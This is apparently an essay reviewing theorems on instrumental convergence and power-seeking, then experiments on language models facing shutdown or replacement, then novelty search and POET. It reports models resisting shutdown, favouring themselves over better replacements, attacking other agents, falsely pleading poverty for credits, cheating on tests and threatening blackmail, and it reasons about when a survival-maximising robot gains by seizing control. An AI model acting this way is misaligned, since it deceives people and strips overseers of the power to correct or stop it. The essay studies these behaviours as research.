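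Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others; their theorem doesn't prove it. A robot can keep three rooms open, for example, without taking anything from anyone.

### One goal needs no average

If the robot gets one point for each step it is on and nothing when it is off, it is certain to avoid the off switch, and we can know this without counting permutations. The permutations are also a poor guide to what a designer might have intended. "Survive" gives 0 to being off and 1 to each room. Its other three permutations each give 0 to one room and 1 to both the remaining rooms and being off. None of them is a plausible reading of "survive", because the robot would score the same whether it was off or in either of those two rooms.

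A designer who wants the robot to switch itself off can likewise achieve this with a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, even though three of the four permutations of that reward would make the robot stay on. Turner and colleagues recognise that the permutations are not all equally likely, because designers try to choose good reward functions. They add that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

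"Learn" is a particular goal too, and it favours staying on only while one of the rooms still has something to teach the robot.

The theorem is more useful when the criterion leaves the agent's goal uncertain. For example, the robot whose charger was always under a lamp might be seeking chargers or light. To apply the theorem to such an agent, researchers have to drop the assumption that its policy is optimal and decide which goals training is likely to produce.

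### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker requirement called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever its settings lead it to choose death, a suitable swap of those settings makes it choose survival. In their Pac-Man example, the agent can be caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If it values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, it dies. Of the six ways to assign these values, two lead to death and four to fruit. A program that picks an outcome at random is also trivially retargetable, but one that always chooses the ghost is not.

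The requirement excludes agents too weak to reach the alternatives. In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no change to its rewards can make it leave. A better algorithm could explore three more rooms and find a sword. It stays in the first room if a key there is worth more than the sword, but leaves if Owen swaps the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore more inclined to seek power, but they describe this as speculation.

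An agent's tendency to survive also depends on whether it chooses between moves or outcomes. Suppose that four of the five first moves kill the agent and the fifth keeps it alive. An agent that takes the move with the most points attached will die under most assignments of points, because more moves are deadly than safe. An agent that looks ahead and chooses between outcomes will usually survive, because more outcomes are open to it if it stays alive. So the tendency to survive is found in agents that take consequences into account, either because they plan or because training has rewarded them for results.

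### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the theorem to the goal an agent learns. They consider the set of all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. They then assume that the learned goal is drawn at random from this set.

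Suppose that, after training, the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down. Training did not depend on the rewards for these new states, so swapping those rewards turns one goal consistent with training into another. If there are n states that the agent could keep returning to, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals, excluding those for which both options are equally good. That is at least 75% for n = 3 and 99% for n = 99.

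The result depends on how the model scores shutdown. The robot receives the reward for being off only once, but it can collect the reward for a room repeatedly. The discount factor γ must be high enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one. If the robot needs ten steps to reach a room and then stays there, its visits add up to about 3.9 at γ = 0.9, but only 0.67 at γ = 0.8. Rewards must also be non-negative, because a patient robot that lost points at every step would usually do better to shut down, as AIμ did.

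The least convincing assumption is that the goal is chosen at random from those that fit training. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents chose the yellow gem over the red line far more often than a random choice between colour and shape would produce. Training evidently favours some of the goals that fit over others, and it could favour either accepting shutdown or resisting it. Krakovna and Kramar list random choice among the assumptions they want future work to relax.

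The theorems also assume that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. A robot that trained in a workshop and later finds an off switch on the workshop wall doesn't meet this condition, because it can still go back to those states, and what it learned about them still matters.

If Owen trains a robot with "learn" as the fitness criterion in a building without an off switch, its training score doesn't show what the robot will do when it finds one. The theorem is a reason not to assume that the robot will let people switch it off. But 99% is the share of goals in a set, and it can be read as the probability that Owen's robot will resist being switched off only if training picks a goal from that set at random.

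### Taking the kitchen apart

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly and don't average over goals. Their agent acts in a world divided into regions. It can spend resources in each region, and some actions produce more resources than they use. It scores every region's final state, adds up the scores and follows the plan with the highest total. They ask what the agent will do in a region whose state doesn't affect that total.

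Their simplest world consists of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose Ruth's robot gets a point for each 1 in the workshop and no points for anything in the kitchen. The workshop starts with three 0s, and the kitchen also has three bits. If the robot leaves the kitchen alone, it can score at most one point, because it has to burn one of the workshop's bits to change another. If it burns all three kitchen bits, it can change all three workshop bits and score three.

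Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will always take resources from such a region if those resources let it do better elsewhere. Caring a little about the region doesn't prevent this. Suppose the robot would lose 1.5 points if it burned anything in the kitchen. It would still burn things there, because doing so gains it two points in the workshop. It would leave the kitchen alone if the loss were 2.5 points.

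They use the model to answer critics who expect powerful AI systems to trade with people, or to leave them alone because resources are plentiful elsewhere. In the model, the agent trades only while it gets more from trading than from taking. Plentiful resources in space don't protect the kitchen either, since the agent can take both. The agent leaves the kitchen alone only if taking it would use more resources than it yielded, or if the agent values the kitchen enough.

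This applies directly to "survive". A robot whose score depends only on its own condition is indifferent to the rest of the building and will use it whenever this improves its chances. But the theorem assumes that taking resources is worthwhile and that the agent can find the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that it may reveal little about which strategies a limited program would discover. They also place the agent outside its environment, so they can represent its death only crudely, for example by removing all its useful actions when certain regions enter certain states. Their model therefore mostly omits the risks of gathering resources, which can make a real robot stop after one spare battery.

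### Which kinds of power are always useful?

The theorems so far depend on rewards added up step by step or on a world divided into regions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, whose expected value it maximises. He draws the agent's values at random from a distribution that favours no outcome, rules out no set of values and makes complete indifference infinitely unlikely.

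A goal is weakly convergent if this random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the goal as to choose the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. An agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Tarsney shows that whether power is a weakly, strictly or absolutely convergent goal depends on how one compares two such ranges.

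| The more powerful option offers | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Everything the other offers, and improvements in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the other's range with outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, and improvements in every direction | Strict |

Survival and information, somewhat idealised, are both examples of the first row. A robot that stays on can usually do nothing and so produce the same result as one that is off. A robot that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. In each case the robot keeps its old options and may gain new ones, so surviving and learning are useful to agents with many other goals. Money or energy might count as an improvement in every direction, but only if they help with every aim.

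Gallow objects that some definitions of power make power useful by definition. Tarsney grants that his first two results are simple, but points out that they also have an implication for risk: if an agent prefers the more powerful option, it will accept at least a small chance of a bad outcome to reach it.

Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank all such options in a way that predicts which ones random agents will choose. A version of his example has ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves each of the rest at 1/12.

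| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent is satisfied by any outcome except one and wants protection from it, while the second is satisfied by only one outcome and wants help in reaching it. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common. A robot told only to survive resembles the first agent, because any outcome in which it isn't destroyed satisfies its goal. It should therefore prefer defences to wider influence, unless gaining influence is the best way to protect itself.

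An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty) or something close to it, because almost every agent values such power highly, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of a superhuman AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than that of one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Even when near-absolute power is within reach, an agent might dislike the act of seeking it, regardless of what it would gain. Tarsney also notes that power need not come at other people's expense. If four friends order a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggests, all four have absolute power over the toppings.

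### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He argues that the case for expecting catastrophe depends on the third claim, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

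The first claim is well supported. Tarsney proves a version of it under weak assumptions about what the agent wants, although the result leaves many options unranked.

Thorstad objects to the move to the second claim. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This objection is strong for agents that care about many things, but much weaker for an agent that maximises only a broad goal such as "survive", because it has no other values to keep it from pursuing whatever is useful to that goal. The objection regains some force if "survive" was only the training score, because training can produce an agent with other values.

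Thorstad's first objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it concerns avoiding shutdown rather than taking control. He reports a related argument from Gallow, whose work suggests that agents with random desires may be biased towards keeping options open. Such a bias makes some choices more likely but guarantees none of them. It is also not a bias towards making those options as secure as possible, and getting rid of people might reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Thorstad's objection matters less when the concern is shutdown itself, since a robot that resists being switched off is a problem for its owners whether or not it also tries to take control.

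Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had nine end states and the rooms had three, the highest of twelve random rewards would be in Dreamland three times out of four, so the same counting argument would predict that most agents go there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the nine end states as one outcome. But then the count depends on which states the agent treats as different, and the number of states in the model is not enough to predict where most agents go.

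Defenders can give a better answer using Tarsney's approach. An agent that stays out of Dreamland can still leave the outside world as it would have been if the agent had gone in. Staying out therefore allows every outside-world outcome that going in allows, and more, however many dreams there are. This argument works for agents that care about the outside world, but it doesn't cover an agent that enjoys dreaming or wants to be off for its own sake.

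Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from permutations of its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, and blackmailing or murdering her even lower. Most permutations of these numbers would make him a criminal, but he could not easily have ended up with any of them, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either. This is the strongest of the objections, and it also applies to the result of Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that the goal is chosen at random from those that fit the training.

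Defenders have replied that training may fail to remove the desire for power, or may even strengthen it. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that systems that plan strategically to achieve problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power by default. He also considers the possibility that it isn't very hard to train them not to, since evolution, unlike an AI developer's training, wasn't aimed at preventing power-seeking. Ngo and colleagues go further in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They argue that an agent seeking power would behave well while it expected its supervisors to punish bad behaviour, so it would earn high rewards and training would reinforce the goals behind its behaviour. This could explain how such goals persist, but not how they arise, because the agent in the argument already has them.

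The step from power-seeking to catastrophe also requires severe misalignment. Thorstad points out that a system which valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would give little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or enough weight to its other goals to outweigh that harm. He doubts that capable language models would be so badly misaligned, and reports that GPT-4o, when he gave it the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would act. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently understood METR's tasks and cheated on them anyway, though cheating on a test is much less serious than trying to take control of the world.

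Whether a robot that maximises survival should try to take control depends mostly on its opportunities. Suppose it has a 99% chance of surviving if it leaves people in charge, is certain to survive if it takes control, and will be destroyed if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. If people were about to switch it off and it had only a 10% chance of surviving without trying, an 11% chance of success would be enough.

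## What do language models do when their survival is at stake?

The theorems are about ideal agents or agents with randomly drawn goals. Language models are neither, but researchers can put them in situations where they might run out of energy, or where somebody plans to replace them or switch them off.

The results mean different things depending on the model's instructions. If somebody tells a model to survive and it tries to, it has only followed an instruction. A model with a task may avoid shutdown because shutdown would leave the task unfinished, as instrumental convergence predicts. If nobody has mentioned survival or set a task, the behaviour must have another cause.

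Researchers have offered three main explanations. Survival may be a means to a task, in which case a model should accept replacement by a system that would do the task better. Models may be imitating human text, in which people and animals usually try to stay alive. If so, their behaviour should change with their role or the story they seem to be in. Or the instructions may be unclear, so that the model misjudges what people want, in which case clearer instructions should stop the behaviour.

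### Agents with no goal at all

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. The design follows Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for sugar. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and each energy source provided 50. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to produce an offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contained these rules and a warning that agents would die if their energy fell below zero, but no instruction to survive or pursue any other goal.

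The agents looked for energy anyway. A single agent running on GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps. In a version without sharing or attacks, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced so readily that their population grew exponentially.

A survival instinct doesn't easily explain why the agents reproduced. Most parents reproduced when they had little more than the required 150 units of energy, which left them with almost none. Few died, because energy was plentiful, but an agent that cared only about its own survival would have kept its reserves. The agents may have been imitating living things, or using one of the few actions available.

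Not all the agents gathered energy without limit either. When the researchers capped the population at 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stayed put could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other immediately. In half the tests, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

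| Model | Attacked, original prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, original prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
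| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations for sharing fit six trials per model and prompt. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five with the original prompt and in one with the added sentence. A gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence made no difference. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are also uncertain, because the paper's text describes the opposite pattern from its table.

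Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than an attempt to win. If the drop is real, imitation explains it at least as well, since the added sentence turned a story about starvation into one about a game. The original prompt had also encouraged the starvation story. It included the option to "attack and kill" others for energy, each agent's age as "steps survived", and a request for the agent's thoughts and feelings.

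Imitation doesn't explain which human behaviour a model will copy, though. People in stories about starvation sometimes kill and sometimes share. GPT-4o mostly attacked, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly shared, and five of the eight models never attacked. All eight had learned from large amounts of human text, so their later training probably accounts for some of the difference. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback.

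### Deciding on one's own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. The candidate always had the better average test score, by up to 5 percentage points.

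Suppose the current system scores 80% and the candidate 82%. A model might argue that two points don't justify the cost and risk of switching when it plays the current system, but call the same gap a decisive advantage when it plays the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model makes both choices, keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. A model that always recommended upgrading, or always recommended against it, would have a rate of 0%.

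Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning, had the highest at 77.7%, GPT-5.2 had 61.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at 3.5%.

Survival as a means to a task doesn't explain these results well, because the candidate scored better at the work. A model that valued its own operation only for the results should usually have stepped aside. The models might have been arguing for whichever side they had to represent, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked them to compare the two systems as outsiders. The models' choices as the candidate consistently matched their choices as outsiders. In the most biased models, choices as the current system matched the outsider choices only weakly or tended to go the other way. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resisting replacement, not from overselling the candidate.

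This still doesn't show that the models wanted to survive. Each one defended the system whose role the prompt had assigned to it, and recommended replacing that same system when given the other role. People who are about to lose their jobs also talk about their record and the drawbacks of change, so a model trained on human text could produce these arguments without any concern for itself.

The researchers then added different sentences to the prompt for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one that answered directly and one that reasoned at length first.

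| Added to the prompt | Self-preservation rate, direct answers | Self-preservation rate, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The researchers will also ask a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

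Without an added sentence, the reasoning version's rate had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. Some of the smaller differences in the last column may therefore be chance, but the drop to 3.2% is less likely to be.

Unclear instructions explain part of the bias. Nobody had told the models how large an improvement would justify an upgrade, and the bias shrank as the gap between the two systems grew. But the direct version still favoured itself in 32.1% of cases after a clear instruction to accept replacement.

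Extended reasoning reduced the bias in other models too. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. According to Migliarini and colleagues, a model that thinks for longer may compare the scores more carefully, or it may be more likely to recognise a test of self-preservation and give the answer the testers want.

The bias also appeared when keeping the current system was clearly dangerous. In one version, the current system produced malicious code or insecure software components more often than the candidate did. The six models tested had bias rates between 31% and 78%, although three were less biased than in the ordinary version.

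A low rate doesn't always show good judgement. When the researchers used the models' real names and their published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival in 51% to 100% of trials. It even accepted GPT-5, which had scored lower on a test of graduate-level science. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. This looks more like a bias towards its own product family than towards staying in operation, since either replacement would have ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's use.

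### Training a model to argue for itself

If models can learn self-preservation from text, training them on suitable text should make them more self-preserving. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on examples chosen to make it treat its continued operation as worth protecting.

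They compared three kinds of example. GPT-4.1 wrote the first kind from a description of the intended behaviour. For the second, it rewrote these answers to make the model's own reasons for continuing more explicit. One rewritten answer, to "Are you alive?", denied being biologically alive, then explained that a shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated knowledge of the user. The third kind kept the recommendation to continue and the practical arguments, but removed the model's personal stake.

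The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model talked to each one for up to eight turns, and a judge model scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. Training examples with the most explicit personal reasons had the strongest effect. In one conversation, a model acting as a university help desk received repeated requests for a short note about an account migration. It used the note to argue for keeping itself available, and the judge gave it 8 out of 10, although it had neither refused an instruction nor deceived anyone.

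The experiment shows that a small amount of deliberate training can teach a model to argue for its own survival in new situations. It is weaker evidence that ordinary human text has the same effect, because the examples were written for this training and concerned an AI system's own shutdown. The third kind of example still contained arguments for continuing, so de la Fuente and Conmy did not compare training on reasons with training without them.

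### Fifteen days of earning energy

Simulated societies give agents more time and more ways to stay alive. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) ran five of them for up to 15 days, each starting with ten agents. Four societies each used a single language model, and the fifth used a mixture. Agents had roles such as scientist or engineer and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking and voting. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the tools let agents punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings.

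Accounts differ on whether anyone told the agents to survive. SAN's news report *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* says the researchers did. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, by Emergence AI, the company behind the simulation, describes a world with no overall goal, in which agents had goals related to their roles and had to earn energy by taking certain actions. So even without a direct instruction to survive, the agents had to survive to do anything else.

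The table shows one representative run per world. The last column counts the times an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none left, as confirmed by the simulation's accounts.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | False pleas for credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
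| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 7 |

These results don't support the simple explanation that agents broke the rules to survive. All ten agents survived both in the world with no crimes and in the world with the most. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days and died out. In a separate breakdown for the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations instead of 352. Only 24 of these were thefts, the one type that directly brings in resources, while 158 were acts of violence and 55 were arson.

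The false pleas are better evidence. Typically, an agent that still had credits announced that it had none, was about to shut down and needed someone to send it one. The Claude agents did this most often, though they committed no crimes. They may have been building reserves beyond their immediate needs, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect, or imitating a common human fraud. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

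According to Emergence AI, the GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions needed to survive and were all dead within seven days. Masumori and Ikegami had concluded that all the models they tested showed survival-oriented behaviour, but their agents had only a few actions to choose from, and the prompt explained what each one did. Emergence AI's agents had over 120 tools, some of which they had to discover for themselves, so even an agent that was trying to survive could have failed to find out how.

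In the mixed world, an agent called Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal. It called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" in its diary. Mira ran on Gemini and was one of the two most violent agents in that world. A fixed drive to survive doesn't easily explain its vote, but a model acting out a tragic story might well have voted that way.

The other agents in a world may also affect an agent's behaviour. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude agents committed no violations when they lived only with each other and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed world. Three violations are too few to establish Emergence AI's claim that the Claude agents adopted coercive tactics from the others.

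The researchers ran each world several times and report that events followed a similar general course each time, though the exact numbers varied. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best and make no statistical claims about which model is safer.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Masumori and Ikegami also gave agents the task of going north and collecting a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version and led through poison in the other, where the prompt warned agents that they would die soon after stepping on the poison.

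With a safe path, seven of the eight models complied in every trial, and GPT-4o-mini complied in half. With poison in the way, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83.3% of trials, and the other four complied in only 33.3%. These figures also fit six trials per model and version. If so, total compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials to 31, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

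Masumori and Ikegami interpret the models' avoidance of the poison as self-preservation overriding the task. But the models that always complied averaged only 6.7 for progress north, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe path. The poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure had nothing to gain by entering it. The instruction also didn't specify whether the treasure was worth the agent's life, and people who send a robot to fetch something usually want it to return.

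Three of the largest models put the task ahead of their own survival every time. This tendency to finish a task whatever happens may help in a treasure hunt, but it can also make a model hard to switch off.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether thirteen models would resist shutdown while working through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

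Nobody had told these models to allow the shutdown, and it would have interrupted their assigned work. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were still ambiguous, because a model had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so. They explicitly told three leading models to comply by carrying on and asking for the next problem. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared completely, even when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

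The second result is the strongest evidence in these experiments against a desire to survive for its own sake, because a model with that desire should have resisted more once it knew that the shutdown would be permanent. The result fits two other explanations. Models may have resisted because the instructions were unclear, and the reason made the request easier to understand. Or they may have resisted in order to finish the maths problems, which a more capable system could presumably solve. To separate these two explanations, researchers could tell a model that its replacement would never finish the work. A model that resisted shutdown only for the sake of the task would then still have a reason to resist.

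Palisade responds to the charge that its instructions were ambiguous by saying that clearer ones didn't always work. Schlatter and colleagues told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its current task, which leaves little doubt about which request comes first, but it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% only when they added that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

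Grok 4 could apparently understand the request, but it gave the task more weight until the wording became extreme. That would be a problem for its owners even if it had no interest in surviving, because they can't foresee every case where they will need such strong wording. Thorstad doesn't name the three models in the follow-up, so the explanations that worked on them may not work on Grok 4.

### Why Thorstad considers the evidence thin

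The best-known example is Anthropic's test of Claude 4 in 2025. The model could work out from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad doesn't expect critics to deny that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future models will do so if developers don't intervene. He disputes the further claim that models will resist shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. He also points out that resistance isn't always bad. For example, few people would want a model that controlled a hospital's power supply to accept a shutdown request from just anyone.

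He treats Palisade's study as the most comprehensive test so far but gives four reasons for not drawing a broad conclusion from it. The study used maths problems that couldn't cause serious harm, so the models never had to choose between accepting shutdown and causing a disaster. This is his best reason, because a model may continue a harmless task against instructions and still stop when people are in danger. The blackmail test involved harm to a person, but the harm was far smaller than a catastrophe.

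Thorstad also warns against drawing a general conclusion from one study of one task. The role-swap test adds many more models and scenarios, so the evidence for a bias towards keeping one's place no longer depends on Palisade's maths problems. But the models in that test only gave recommendations, and none had to interfere with anything to stay in operation, so the test adds little evidence about what a model would do to prevent a shutdown.

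His third reason is that the problem lies mostly with Grok 4, which other researchers already consider unusually risky. That is true when the tests include an instruction to comply. When they don't, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and owners may not always remember to include the instruction.

The last reason is that better explanations removed the resistance in the follow-up. Thorstad concludes that developers should clearly state and explain shutdown requests, especially where a catastrophe could result. In an emergency, however, the person making the request may not have time to explain it carefully, and a model with a task to finish may have to respond to a request of only a few words.

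## What can be done instead of maximising a single score?

Clearer instructions stopped several language models from resisting shutdown, but an evolutionary algorithm can't read instructions, and a capable model may still exploit whatever score its developers train it on. Some engineers therefore drop the objective. Others limit it, write it in a language that can express more than a reward for each step, or let people decide what counts as success.

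### Searching without an objective

An objective can lead a search away from its own solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together. A search that scored candidates by the distance between the fingers would discard every candidate that started correctly. The paper calls such an objective deceptive. Its alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

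The designer first chooses how to describe a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the point where it finished its run. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and record where it finishes.
2. Calculate its novelty, which is the average distance from that point to the k nearest finishing points in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
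3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Copy the most novel candidates with small random changes.

If k is 3 and the nearest finishing points are 2, 3 and 4 units away, the robot scores 3. A robot that finishes in a crowded corner scores close to zero, even if the corner is right beside the goal. The experimenters use the goal only to decide when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with an ordinary fitness score, the robot's closeness to the goal at the end of its run. Their mazes had dead ends near the goal. They used the same evolutionary algorithm and settings for both methods, changing only the score.

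| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while search guided by the fitness score needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later reported that novelty search solved an even more deceptive maze in 48 of 100 runs, while objective-based search never solved it.

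Novelty search also evolved two-legged robots that walked further than those selected for walking. The first robots fall over, and a score for distance favours the ones that fall furthest forward. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, and eventually the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright.

The results in the last column of the table are much worse because a robot could leave the maze and wander across open ground. It could then keep reaching new places indefinitely without learning anything about walls, much as a curious agent can keep watching flips of a fair coin without learning to predict them.

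Novelty search avoids deception, but the designer still has to decide which differences between behaviours count. When Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated places far apart in the maze as the same if they were equally far from the goal.

### A minimum to pass

Novelty search scores a robot that breaks down somewhere new as highly as one that arrives there intact. A minimal criterion, which candidates must meet before they can reproduce, can prevent this. Suppose a robot must still be running after 1,000 steps. One that would last a million steps then has no advantage over one that would last 1,001, so selection doesn't favour building up reserves for later. But if no early robot lasts 1,000 steps, none can reproduce and the search never starts.

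The condition can also apply to tasks. Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley used it in 2017 to evolve a growing collection of mazes, each solvable by at least one agent. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) went further in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, which kept training agents while creating new tasks for them.

POET starts with an easy obstacle course and a neural network that learns to make a simulated two-legged robot walk across it. Once the network does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap or raising a tree stump. It tests the existing networks on the new course and keeps the course only if it is neither too hard for all of them nor too easy for any. A copy of the best network then starts learning on the new course, while the original continues on the old one.

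Networks can also move between courses. Clune (2019) reports in *AI-GAs* that a network often got stuck on its own course until a network from another course replaced it and eventually did much better. Nobody had to work out in advance on which course a network would learn the missing skill.

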